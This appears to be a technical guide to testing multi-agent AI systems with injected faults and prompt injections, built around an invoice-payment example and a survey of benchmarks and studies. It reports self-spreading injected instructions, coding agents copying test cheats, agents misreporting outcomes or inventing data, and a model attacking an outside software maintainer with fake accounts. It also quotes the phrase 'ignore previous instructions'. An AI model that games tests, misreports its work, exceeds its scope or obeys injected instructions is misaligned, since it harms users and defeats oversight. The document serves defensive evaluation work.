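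Cheats spread even after an AI reviewer rejected them. The reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then read the code also cheated. Vaid suggests that the verdict "accepted" acts as permission and that the code itself shows agents how to cheat, which would explain why rejected code still had an effect. A company that flags a false account number but leaves it in the agents' shared notes may have a similar problem. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats would stop the spread.

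Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. On the first problem, cheating grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds, and 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating reached 34% in networks with random links and 26% in those with tight clusters, but there were too few networks to be sure that the layout made a difference. On the second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

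An honest agent's warning to the team about the faulty test worked best early. After the warning, 20% of agents still cheated if the record had not labelled the cheat, and 82% did if the record already described it as accepted.

Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study where an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of models may not carry over to other settings. About 80% of the 20,111 agents in Vaid's experiments ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test.

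### Instructions that order their own spread

A hostile instruction can include an order to pass it on to other agents. Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, tested such self-copying instructions with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. When each agent in a chain saw only part of the message history, ordinary injected instructions rarely got past the second agent. Only the self-copying ones could reach later agents, though they succeeded about 20% less often than when all the agents shared one history.

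In simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that met in pairs, the infection spread quickly and then levelled off. In the largest town, it reached all 50 agents in about 11 turns. The infection soon died out unless it inflated its own importance score in the agents' memories.

Newer models resist such instructions better. In *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), one agent in a team of six coding agents started with a self-spreading belief. A belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but not among those running GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Harmless beliefs, such as devotion to whales, generally spread more easily. A brief warning in the agents' standing instructions stopped nearly all of the spread, and few agents adopted the belief when it had to pass through an intermediary.

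In longer chains, some of these messages kept spreading but lost their original content. One that began as a message about American dominance ended as praise for the software the agents ran on. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that messages with an instruction to copy them exactly could keep their content over many handoffs.

This is one way hostile instructions may spread differently from accidental errors. A wrong total spreads only because the payer needs a total, but an instruction that includes an order to copy it can keep spreading even where it has no use. Vaid's cheats spread without such an order because they solved a problem that every agent had.

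An accidental error is hard to detect because it looks like ordinary work. A warning can prepare the payer for strange orders but doesn't help it identify wrong totals. An attack's chance of success also depends on where the attacker places the instruction. In the invoice example, only the payer can move money, so an instruction hidden in the supplier's page works only if the researcher includes it in the summary. If the researcher passes on 10% of hostile instructions and the payer obeys 10% of those that arrive, the attack succeeds in 1% of exposed runs. The same instruction in the address book would reach the payer directly and succeed in 10%, provided that the attacker could write there.

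## Deciding whether the agent was misled, and at which step

Four payers could each send €8,400 for a €4,800 invoice and still deserve different verdicts. In each run below, the tester changed the total in the researcher's summary at step 4.

| Run | What the payer saw | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the summary, because the company gives it no access to the invoice | It had no means of knowing |
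| B | Only the summary, although it could have opened the invoice | It failed to check |
| C | The invoice, but only after paying | It checked too late |
| D | The invoice, before paying | It ignored evidence it had |

An oracle is the rule, program, model or person that decides whether a run went wrong. A script that reads the bank's records is a good oracle for the payment and would correctly mark all four runs as failures, but it cannot show the company what to fix. A better model would not help in run A, where the payer needs access to the invoice, but it might help in run D, where the payer had everything it needed.

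### False statements and counterevidence

*SSCBench*, by Xincheng He and colleagues, separates cases like these. The researchers injected false statements into the tool results of simulated airline and shop agents, then located four events in each run:

- **Delivery:** the false statement reaches the agent.
- **Counterevidence (T_E):** the agent has received enough information to contradict the statement.
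- **First use (T_S):** the agent writes a message or makes a call that depends on the affected fact, whether it gets the fact right or wrong.
- **First faulty reliance (T_U):** the agent treats the false statement as true.

A run counts as adoption if it contains at least one faulty reliance, which excludes looking up a doubtful value to check it. The researchers then compare T_E with T_S to classify runs by whether the counterevidence arrives before first use, after it or never. They use T_S instead of T_U because an agent that resists the false statement never reaches T_U, which would leave its run unclassified.

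Counterevidence must meet five conditions. Its source must be at least as authoritative as the source of the false statement. It must concern the same thing and the same state or request. The tester must not have altered it to match the fault. It must also be enough to contradict the statement, given the information the agent already has. In the invoice example, the original invoice is valid counterevidence to a false total in the summary. Last month's invoice is not valid because it concerns a different payment. A remark by the researcher that the total seems high is not valid either.

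### A flight change that never happened

In one of the benchmark's cases, a user asks an airline agent to change a flight. The tester blocks the update, leaving the reservation unchanged, but lets the tool report success. The agent could discover this by rereading the reservation. In one run, it tells the user that the flight has changed and rereads the reservation only afterwards. In another, it rereads the reservation first and still makes the same false claim, ignoring evidence that the agent in the first run had not yet seen.

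The researchers used four operators with 30 cases each. They accepted a case only if the agent could obtain the counterevidence through ordinary tool calls before first use, which rules out situations like run A. Five models (two from DeepSeek, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5) produced 1,191 faulted runs. The main results use one run per model and case.

| False statement | Where the counterevidence is | Runs that adopted it |
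|---|---|---|
| Return flight has an earlier date | Same tool result, which also gives the outbound flight | 149 of 149 |
| Payment method has the wrong category | Same tool result, in the payment identifier | 89 of 150 |
| Ordered item has a different option | Product record, once the agent has matched it to the order | 47 of 58 |
| Flight change succeeded | Reservation, if the agent rereads it | 101 of 141 |

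Of the 101 runs that adopted the false success message, 17 had received the counterevidence before first use, 27 received it afterwards and 57 never did. The results for each model also give the number of runs in each group that did not adopt it:

| Agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs | Adopted the false message |
|---|---|---|
| Before first use | 57 | 17 (30%) |
| After first use | 27 | 27 (100%) |
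| Never | 57 | 57 (100%) |

Agents that had the evidence in time usually used it, and the rest always believed the tool, so the overall adoption rate of 72% describes neither group well. The comparison doesn't show that timing caused the difference, because an agent that rereads a reservation may also be more careful in other ways.

Two models can also have the same adoption rate for different reasons. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra both adopted the false message every time, but DeepSeek never saw the unchanged reservation in its 30 runs, while Terra saw it too late in 20 of 25. GPT-5.6 Luna saw it in time in all 29 runs and adopted the message in one. Terra might improve a lot if it reread the reservation before replying.

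The agent is not blameless in the 57 runs without counterevidence, because it could have looked for some. Whether it should have depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Rereading every record after every update would be wasteful, but confirming a bank transfer takes only one extra call. The interface also affects whether the agent looks. When the researchers removed a cue that prompted agents to reread the reservation, the number that saw it in time fell from 54 of 115 to none, and the number that adopted the false message rose from 76 to all 115. In a separate check, the researchers made the reservation agree with the false message. As expected, all 56 agents then adopted the message, compared with 47 of 56 before.

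The altered return date produced the clearest failures of judgement. Every run adopted the false date, even though the same tool result contained evidence against it. That evidence was in the agent's context, but the model may not have compared the two dates.

An agent's final statement is a poor guide to when it went wrong. In 27 runs, the agent saw the unchanged reservation too late, and in 26 of those it no longer endorsed the false message by the end. In another 17 runs, the agent saw the reservation in time but adopted the message anyway, and in 14 of those it still endorsed the message at the end. An agent may also correct its statement without undoing the damage. For example, a payment agent that discovers the true total after the transfer can report the mistake, but it has already sent the money.

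Repeated runs of the same model on the same case can fall into different groups, as happened in 11 of 89 sets. A tester therefore has to find the counterevidence and the first use in every run instead of reusing one label for the case.

### How automatic judges did

Three people independently reviewed 120 of the faulted runs, and a fourth settled their disagreements. In 84 of the 86 runs where all three located a first faulty reliance, they chose the same step. The researchers then compared automatic methods with the final labels.

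The table gives an F1 score for detecting adoption. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged runs that adopted the fault) with recall (the share of adopting runs that the method flagged) and equals 1 for a perfect method. The last column counts only runs where the method gave a verdict.

| Method | F1 for adoption | Exact first wrong step | Flagged although the agent resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
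| Format check on tool results | 0.00 | 0% | 0 of 32 |
| Rules learned from clean databases | 0.77 | 0% | 29 of 32 |
| Language model | 0.64 | 34% | 15 of 22 |
| Language model, told how to recognize counterevidence | 0.82 | 49% | 16 of 20 |
| AgentRx, a diagnosis tool, with similar help | 0.82 | 51% | 16 of 30 |
| Step-finding prompt from an earlier benchmark | – | 47% | – |

A score of 0.82 is lower than a judge would get by always answering "adopted". The agent adopted the fault in 88 of the 120 runs, so that judge would have a precision of 73% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 0.85. The last column shows more directly that the judges mostly detected whether a run contained a fault, rather than whether the agent relied on it.

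AgentRx found over 90% of adoptions when the counterevidence appeared in the run, but only 9% when it never did. In the latter case, a judge that reads only the trajectory has much the same difficulty as the agent, because nothing in the trajectory contradicts the tool's success message.

The benchmark's own software did far better. It extracts each later reference to the affected fact and classifies it using definitions written for that fault. Its label for whether the agent adopted the false value matched the human label in 111 of 120 runs, and it identified the same first wrong step in 75 of the 79 runs where both the software and the human found one. Anyone who injects a fault can build this kind of check, because they know the false value, the true value and where the true value is stored.

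### Turning injected faults into labelled failures

When an agent fails in ordinary use, nobody has a record of which step was corrupted. Researchers therefore use injected faults to train and test models for locating the faulty step. Who&When, a human-labelled benchmark from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), is an important comparison.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, define the step responsible for a failure as the earliest one whose correction would turn the failure into a success. They label it in two ways. If a run succeeded, they corrupt a randomly chosen step, let the system continue, and label that step as the cause if the run now fails. If a run failed without an injected fault, a language model that is given the right answer proposes a small correction at each step in turn, and they label the first step whose correction makes the run succeed.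 This gave them over 2,000 labelled failures, which they used to train a small model, AgenTracer-8B.

They tested it on Who&When against larger models from 2025. These are the results when the models did not know the right answer to the task:

| | Right step, hand-built system | Right step, generated systems | Right agent, hand-built system | Right agent, generated systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
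| AgenTracer-8B | 21% | 37% | 64% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19% | 39% | 50% | 51% |

Training clearly helped the 8-billion-parameter model, since the untrained version found the right step in only 3% and 6% of runs. It is much less certain that the trained version, AgenTracer-8B, is better than Claude at finding the step. AgenTracer-8B scored 21% and Claude 19% on the 58 runs from the hand-built system, a difference of one run. On test data that Zhang and colleagues labelled by their own method, AgenTracer-8B found the step in 58% of mathematics runs but 19% of coding runs.

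*Aegis* also starts from successful runs. A language model changes what one or more agents read or replaces what they write, aiming for a particular type of error, and the run enters the dataset only if it fails. The label names the agents and the types of error but not the step. After training on these runs, a 14-billion-parameter model's F1 for naming the faulty agents rose from 36% to 77% on injected failures, but only from 50% to 51% on Who&When. For naming agents, the model seems to have learned mainly to recognize the injected errors, although the paper describes the transfer to human-labelled failures as strong.

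### When the label is wrong

A run can fail after an injection for unrelated reasons. Suppose a system fails a task in 20% of clean runs, and a tester corrupts a different step in each of five runs, with none of the corruptions having any effect. There is a 67% chance that at least one run fails and the tester blames a harmless step. When the tester instead looks for a correction that rescues a failed run, a replay can succeed by chance and make an irrelevant correction look effective. Repeating each replay, and also replaying the run with no change, would expose both mistakes.

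*Aegis* reduces this risk by setting the temperature to 0 and fixing the random seed, but Bjarnason and colleagues found that a temperature of 0 does not make agents fully repeatable.

If a method regenerates the whole run, the steps before the injection can change too. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) relays this objection to AgenTracer and Aegis from a later benchmark, Who&When Pro, which gives no figure for how often the earlier steps change. Who&When Pro instead replays the recorded steps up to the injection, and it has 12,326 labels made this way.

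A tester who replays a run from a saved state should compare the restored run with the original, because comparing restored copies only with each other can miss errors. Pakhomov and Nijkamp used a fixed script in place of a language model, gave it tools that failed at random, and restored the simulated environment from saved states at 24 points. At a 5% failure rate, copies restored from the same state agreed with each other at all 24 points but differed from the original run at 9 of them. At a 20% failure rate, they differed from the original at 20 points. The saved states had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and including it removed every difference.

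### Several steps can each be enough

Even perfect replay may not single out one step. Suppose the researcher itself writes €8,400 in the summary by mistake, and the payer sends that amount without opening the invoice. Correcting the summary at step 4 would have prevented the wrong payment, and so would checking the invoice just before paying at step 6. Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest such step, which puts the blame on the researcher. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes explicit that this choice is a convention. If adding an instruction to check every total also counts as a correction, the blame could even move to step 1, where the coordinator could have given the payer that instruction.

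*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines the failure step as the earliest one after which failure is inevitable. The payer could still have opened the invoice at any point before it made the transfer, so the failure step under this definition is step 6. A model trained on one definition and tested on the other would lose marks for a sensible answer.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory, to divide responsibility for a failed run among its steps. When a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, correcting either one prevents the failure, so each appears to account for all of it and the two effects add up to 200%. The Shapley value averages the improvement from correcting each step over every order in which the steps could be corrected. Here, the first correction always brings all the improvement, so each step receives 50%. The paper tests the method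 against known answers only in small artificial models.

Some failures have no decisive step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) examined 596 failed runs of airline and shop agents for an action that put the goal out of reach. Only 66 runs, or 11%, contained one. In most of the others, the agent stopped too early. The labels for those runs mark where the agent gave up, which is nearly always near the end.

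On three sets of runs dominated by such failures, a rule that always named the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. When Naagarajan and Streif kept only failures with a confirmed decisive step, the rule did little better than chance. Step accuracy should therefore be reported alongside the accuracy of the best rule that always names the same position. On Who&When, that baseline is 12% for the hand-built system and 16% for the generated ones, so AgenTracer-8B does have some skill at identifying the step.

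Another option is to accept several answers. According to *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), failures often have several plausible explanations, and much of language models' apparent weakness at attributing failures comes from benchmarks that accept only one. *ReplayRCA* (2026) replays the run with the proposed fix instead of checking the answer against a label, and gives credit if the fix works. This suits a company that wants its invoices paid correctly, but it is less suitable for tracing how a fault spread, because an effective fix can come well after the original mistake.

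### Recognizing the fault from the record

AgentChaosBench, the benchmark in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, tests the narrower question of whether a reader of the execution record can tell which fault the tester injected, and where. The label describes the injection, whether or not the agent coped with it. The benchmark's 275 records come from five systems with five inputs each, under ten types of fault and one fault-free condition.

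Scripts checked the labels by comparing each faulted run with a clean run of the same input. To confirm a loop, for example, they required at least three identical tool calls. They found clear signs of nearly every type of fault, but normal variation in running time often hid delayed messages between agents.

Language models that did not know what to look for had far more trouble. The best, DeepSeek V4 Pro, named the right fault in 24.8% of the faulted runs, compared with about 9% for guessing among the eleven conditions. It named the right component in 31% of the faulted runs with a location label, and both in 22%. Its top three guesses included the right fault in 24 of 25 cases of outright tool failure, but in only 1 of 25 cases of a bypassed guardrail.

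Giving the models a clean run for comparison helped when the fault changed something measurable. For one 14-billion-parameter model, the share of oversized responses it recognized rose by 55 percentage points. The clean run did not help with bypassed guardrails, which may be partly a flaw in the test. The paper describes the requests as violating the policy in one place and as harmless in another. A working guardrail would also let a harmless request through, so the record would contain no evidence of the bypass. The clean run made corrupted tool output slightly harder to recognize, perhaps because two plausible outputs can differ even when neither is corrupted.

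### Tracing a hostile instruction to its source

*AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to AgenTracer, traces a suspicious action back to the content that caused it. It is meant for investigations after an indirect prompt injection. In the invoice example, an investigator might start from a payment to an unknown account and want to know whether the instruction to pay came from the supplier's page or the invoice file.

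The system first finds the user request that preceded the action. It then links the tool calls into a graph, using the agent's written reasoning to determine which result led to which call. It compares each call with what the request permits: the kind of action, its target and any conditions, such as a maximum amount. Finally, it traces the calls that exceed this permission to the external content that led to them.

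Yao and colleagues hid successful attacks among 9,000 ordinary tool calls. AgentTracer found the exact line where the hostile instruction entered in 94.17% of cases, averaged over two sets of 300 attacks. In a separate comparison on 100 attacks, it scored 94%, compared with 76% for the best existing method and 70% for the coding agent Codex, which read the logs directly. NeuroTaint had done well in its developers' tests at following altered content, but it found the entry point in only 40% of these attacks. However, the researchers had to rebuild some of the rival systems from their descriptions.

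Much of the accuracy comes from the structured comparison with the user's request. When the researchers instead had a language model judge directly whether each call was legitimate, accuracy fell from 91% to 64%. On runs without an attack, the structured version wrongly flagged 13 of 369 legitimate links in the graph.

The 94% applies to attacks on agents that record their reasoning, after the attack has succeeded and been noticed. AgentTracer also looks for actions the user did not authorize, so it could miss a false statement. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill, AgentTracer treats the bill as authorized to supply the payee and the amount. If a fraudster changed the account number on the bill, the agent would pay the wrong account and the payment would appear authorized.

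### Scripts, model judges and human reviewers

Scripts are the best choice for events with an exact record. A script can confirm delivery from the interceptor's log and read the amount and recipient from the bank's records. It can also find when the payer opened the invoice, if the tester has specified which file contradicts the false total. Scripts are less reliable for judging meaning, such as whether a message that mentions the false total accepts or questions it.

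Language models can identify that difference if the question is precise, but otherwise they substitute their own interpretation. Naagarajan and Streif found that model judges tended to name an early cause when the label marked the point where the agent gave up. Telling one judge about this convention raised its accuracy on one set of runs from 41% to 85%. On the simpler question of whether a run had failed, the same model classified 99% of runs as failures. Repeating a judgement can also change it. *When Agentic Executions Fail* reports that nearly half of DeepSeek V4 Pro's first choices changed when it was run again. Its overall accuracy barely moved, so a stable average doesn't show that the verdict on a particular run is reliable.

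Human reviewers agreed closely in *SSCBench*, where they had written definitions, practised on five runs and did not know which model they were judging. They might agree less on a vague question such as "which step caused the failure?" In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), annotators marked every step that contributed to a failure and discussed ambiguous cases until they agreed. Marking every step is sensible when several contributed, but agreement after discussion does not show how often the annotators would have agreed independently.

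For the invoice test, scripts could determine whether the injection was delivered, when the payer opened the invoice and what the final payment was in every run. A language model could then classify each message or call that mentions the total, using a written definition of adoption. Two people should independently label a sample that includes clean runs and runs in which the payer resisted the false total, because a judge that only detects the injection will mislabel the runs with resistance. The sample should also include runs like B, where the payer never opened the invoice, because AgentRx nearly always missed adoption in such runs.

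## How closely injected faults resemble real failures and attacks

A payer that sends €8,400 for a €4,800 invoice during an experiment has shown that a false total can mislead it. How much the company should worry depends on how closely the experiment resembles the company's real work, which comes down to four questions:

- Does this kind of fault occur?
- If the fault is an attack, could an attacker write at that point?
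- Could the agent have reached this state by itself?
- Does the agent behave as it would outside a test?

An injection can be realistic as an accidental fault but not as an attack. For example, clerks often mistype account numbers in address books, but a fraudster may have no way to enter a false number there.

### Faults that people report

Iannillo and colleagues used bug reports to decide which faults MCP-Injector should inject. They collected 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public repositories of tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. GPT-4o sorted the threads by type of failure and by how long the failure lasted, and two researchers labelled 117 of them by hand as a check. About a quarter of the threads described a failure. These are the shares among the 13,824 failures with a clear type and duration:

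| What the agent would receive | Share |
|---|---|
| An error message | 71.2% |
| A wrong result in a valid format | 13.7% |
| No response | 8.2% |
| A result in the wrong format | 4.0% |
| A late response | 1.5% |
| A result with a small mistake | 1.4% |

Of these failures, 91.3% were permanent, 8.0% intermittent and under 1% transient.

The experiment tested 25 tasks with two models and three agent toolkits under three conditions, which were no injector, an idle injector and injected faults. Each combination was repeated three times, for a total of 1,350 runs. With faults, the average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Most runs still finished, so counting only crashes and timeouts would have missed most of the damage. The larger model, gpt-oss-120B, kept no larger share of its fault-free score than gpt-oss-20B, but the results are too uncertain to rule out a moderate advantage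 for either.

Bug reports over-represent lasting faults. A user whose call fails once and then works has little reason to report it, and a developer can hardly investigate a failure that never happens again. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge this and call their mix a stress profile. They compare it with a study of space missions in which 61.4% of 520 software faults were reliably reproducible, well short of 91%. Wrong values are probably under-reported too, because people don't report errors they haven't noticed.

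Only 9 of the 1,905 faults that reached the agents were transient or intermittent, an even smaller share than in the reports. This is partly because a permanent fault recurs on every later matching call. The fall to 3.23 therefore describes agents whose tools break and stay broken. It does not predict how large the fall would be in ordinary use, because the reports don't show how often tools fail.

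The mix of faults in a test can change the result substantially, even if the agents stay the same. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, agents recovered from 81% of transient faults with an error message and 38% of permanent ones. The average recovery rate would be 42% with nine permanent faults for every transient one, and 60% with equal numbers. Kaynar and colleagues found that agents fabricated an answer in 38% of runs with partial data but only 6% of runs with a locked database, so a test made up mostly of error messages would make fabrication look rare.

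A company's own logs are probably a better guide than public bug reports to the mix of faults its agents encounter. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reports on logs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 working with ServiceNow, a business software platform. Failed and successful tasks had similar rates of tool errors, which suggests that the agent usually recovered from them. However, counting errors in logs misses wrong values in a valid format, because they don't trigger an error.

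Reports about tools also leave out faults inside the agent system. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) covers 13,602 faults from 40 agent systems, including 385 examined by hand. The faults occurred in reasoning and in the coordination of work as well as in tools. In a survey of 145 developers, 83.8% said the paper's fault categories covered the faults they had encountered. Some suggested adding categories for errors of meaning and problems between agents, which would cover a wrong summary from the researcher at step 4.

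None of this evidence covers attackers. Iannillo and colleagues deliberately excluded them, and bug reports would be a poor source of evidence about them anyway, because fraudsters don't report their successful frauds and the tool that delivered the false account number has no bug to fix.

### Places that attackers can reach

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) lists how hostile instructions entered AI systems in 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. The table below shows how many of these cases used each of the main channels for indirect attacks. Some cases used more than one channel, and the table omits rarer channels, such as images and links.

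| Channel | Cases | Counterpart in the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | 10 | The supplier's page |
| Code repository or its list of issues | 7 | – |
| Email | 6 | An invoice that arrives by email |
| Document or other file | 5 | The invoice file |
| Chat message, ticket or web form | 4 | An online form for suppliers |
| Calendar invitation | 2 | – |
| Tool server | 1 | An address book that another company runs |

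Many of these cases are researchers' demonstrations, so the counts reflect which attacks are possible and which channels researchers have studied. They don't measure how often criminals use each channel.

An attacker can sometimes write to a record that looks internal. In a demonstration called ForcedLeak, hostile text entered Salesforce's agent system through a public web form for sales enquiries. The address book in the invoice example belongs to the company, but if suppliers can update their bank details online, anyone who steals a supplier's password can write to it. Testers should ask where each source's content originally comes from, as well as who owns the source.

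No case in the list began in an agent's memory or in a message between agents, because attackers reached those places through another channel. In six cases, the attacker's instruction entered through something like a web page or an email, then stayed in a store that the agent uses in every session, such as its saved memories. In the same way, a fraudster probably cannot edit the researcher's summary at step 4, but could write text on the supplier's page that the researcher then copies into the summary. If a test alters the summary directly, its success rate doesn't account for whether the researcher would have copied that text.

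Real attacks are also cruder than the ones researchers write. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and found injected instructions on 9,676 pages, or about 8 in a million. Website operators had placed 80.6% of these instructions themselves, while users had added 1.8%, for example in comments. Many were meant to keep AI systems away from the content, to detect those systems or to improve someone's reputation. One of the most common was to return random numbers. Searches of two other sources brought the total to about 15,300 instructions, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them.

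Few of the 13 models obeyed the page's instructions in 5,200 trials. The highest rate was 8%, for smaller models that read the page as plain text. The rates were between 0.2% and 1.1% when models read the page with its structure preserved.

The supplier's page could still be unsafe despite these results. Khodayari and colleagues searched for nearly 4,000 known phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", so they would have missed a page that gives a fraudster's account number as the supplier's. Such a page would also look ordinary to a person.

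### States that the agent could reach by itself

In a fresh run, the agents write all of the history before the fault, whereas in an edited transcript the tester writes part of it. This matters because a model's next output depends on the whole history, including its own earlier output. For example, a tester might have the researcher write, "The total is €8,400 and I see no need to check it." If the real researcher always adds up the items, the transcript tests how the payer responds to a message the researcher would not write.

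The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, runs tests that start a model partway through a transcript in which sabotage is already under way. Anthropic's Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Opus 4.6 in 3%, and Opus 4.7 in none. These rates don't measure how often the models would begin sabotage. Multiplying them by the rate at which the models begin sabotage could also underestimate how often they would both begin and continue it, because a model that had started the sabotage itself would have its own reasons for it in the transcript and might be more likely to continue.

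Even an error message can put an agent in an unrealistic state if it arrives in an unusual form. Woo and colleagues gave six models artificial conversations in which a tool call had failed for a temporary reason, so the right response was to repeat it. Five of the models did so in at most 37% of cases when the error was in the tool result, where agents normally find it. The same five almost always acted correctly when a note in the user's message replaced the failed call.

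The same change made the sixth model, Llama 3.1 8B, worse at stopping after errors that no retry could fix, as it did with the larger Llama 3.3 70B. So a tester who puts an error description wherever it is convenient may measure a weakness or strength that the company's agent doesn't have.

Artificial conversations may also be too easy. In histories from real coding sessions, two newer models chose the right action in about 21% and 23% of cases when the error stayed in the tool result, and in 56% and 58% when a new user message included a note. The comparison with the first experiment is rough because the models and the mix of errors differed, but these rates are far below the near-perfect scores in the artificial conversations.

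The form of an error can matter in live runs too. Woo and colleagues gave a coding agent six tasks needing data from a service that refused access. Without the note, the agent reported the problem in 67% of runs with one model and 50% with another. In the remaining runs, it wrote a result file with invented data. With the note, it reported the problem in all 12 runs.

A model can also be less likely to correct a false statement that appears to be its own. Woo and colleagues cite a study in which moving a false claim out of the model's reasoning, without changing a word, raised the rate of explicit correction by 23 to 93 percentage points. Planting €8,400 in the payer's own reasoning, which imitates a mistake by the payer, would therefore be a different experiment from planting it in the researcher's message, which imitates a mistake by its colleague.

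A good place to edit an agent's history is where its software already rewrites it. On long tasks, the software often replaces old messages with a summary, and the model continues from that summary. AISI edited such summaries when it replayed an incident from July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the original test, in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and in 9 of 43 runs it took actions that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to an outsider's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

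Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, restarted the task from just before the malicious code was submitted. They added up to 16 statements to the summary, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They made sure the statements did not contradict one another. A simulator without internet access produced the tool results.

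In one less natural variation, Järviniemi and colleagues added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, although the rest of the summary described preparations for an attack. They note that such an order would normally come from the user or the system's standing instructions. Mythos 5 still continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs. Because the order took an unusual form, it is hard to say how often the model would disobey a normal one.

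### Agents that recognize a test

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated security challenges in which a model could attack someone outside the exercise. They read the models' written reasoning to see whether the models believed their surroundings:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
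| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

Such a test can overstate the danger if the model thinks its target is simulated and attacks more freely than it would in real life, or understate it if the model thinks someone is testing its conduct and behaves better than usual. GPT-6 Astra doubted its tool results so often that Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main analysis of the replay.

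In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), AISI set out to find how a model's failure to reliably act as intended contributed to the attack. In the simulated challenges, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. The later Anthropic models rarely or never attacked, but they also raised this possibility much more often, which makes their better results hard to interpret. They may be better behaved, better at recognizing tests, or both.

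Reading a model's reasoning does not catch every case where it recognizes a test. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the challenge was for, it identified it as an alignment test 45% of the time. Some of those answers may be guesses prompted by the question, so the true rate of recognition during the task is probably between 2% and 45%.

Asking a model what it would do can't replace running it, because its answer can differ from its behavior. When the summary included all 16 statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it continued the attack in every run. Similarly, a payment agent that promises never to pay an unverified account may still pay one in the middle of a long task.

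Models also mistake real surroundings for tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained access to other organizations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Järviniemi and colleagues report that OpenAI found its models showed signs of believing they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic. They therefore recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even if the model wrote that nothing was real.

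In the invoice example, the payer might become suspicious if the bank account has no other transactions or the supplier's website has a single page. A tester can compare how often agents mention a test in clean and faulted runs. If the rate is 2% in clean runs and 30% in faulted ones, the payload is making agents suspect a test and needs rewriting. If the rates are equally high, the simulated environment is the likelier cause.

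Dropping the runs in which the agent mentioned a test would create a new bias. In some of those runs, the false account number will have made the agent suspicious, and an agent that distrusts the number in a test might distrust it in real life too. Without those runs, the agent would look easier to fool. The tester should report the results both with and without them.

### The case for unrealistic injections

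Records of past attacks are a poor guide to new ones. In the list by Brodt and colleagues, none of the three cases from 2023 involved an instruction that persisted across sessions, but five of the twelve from 2024 did. A tester in 2023 who used only documented attacks would not have tried poisoning an agent's memory.

Giving attackers more access than real ones have can also speed up the search for weaknesses. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models and could see the whole conversation, which a criminal who edits a web page usually cannot. Of their more than 271,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded. Every model failed at least sometimes, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Because of the extra access, these rates don't estimate how often a real attack would work. But attacks that succeeded against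 the most robust models also worked 44% to 81% of the time on others, so a criminal who obtained one could use it without seeing the conversation.

Giving the tester an unrealistic advantage makes a good result more convincing. If the payer rejects false accounts even when the tester can read its messages and rewrite the address book, it will probably also reject those of a fraudster who can do neither. A bad result is harder to interpret, because a real fraudster may never gain that access. The company can still learn from it what would happen if, for example, it later opened the address book to suppliers.

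Clumsy injections, such as random characters in an account number, have no such benefit.

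## Combining the results of many injections into one judgement

Once the company in the invoice example has tested all four injection points, it has to choose which weakness to fix first and whether to let the payer move money without a person's approval.

### Weighting each injection point

The chain from injected content to wrong payment supplies most of the formula. An attack also needs someone who can write at that point, and some wrong payments cost more than others:

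risk = access × exposure × adoption given exposure × effect given adoption × severity

Access is the chance that an attacker becomes able to alter the content within the next year. The next three factors come from the injection tests, and severity is the loss if the attack works. The numbers below are invented and do not yet include severity.

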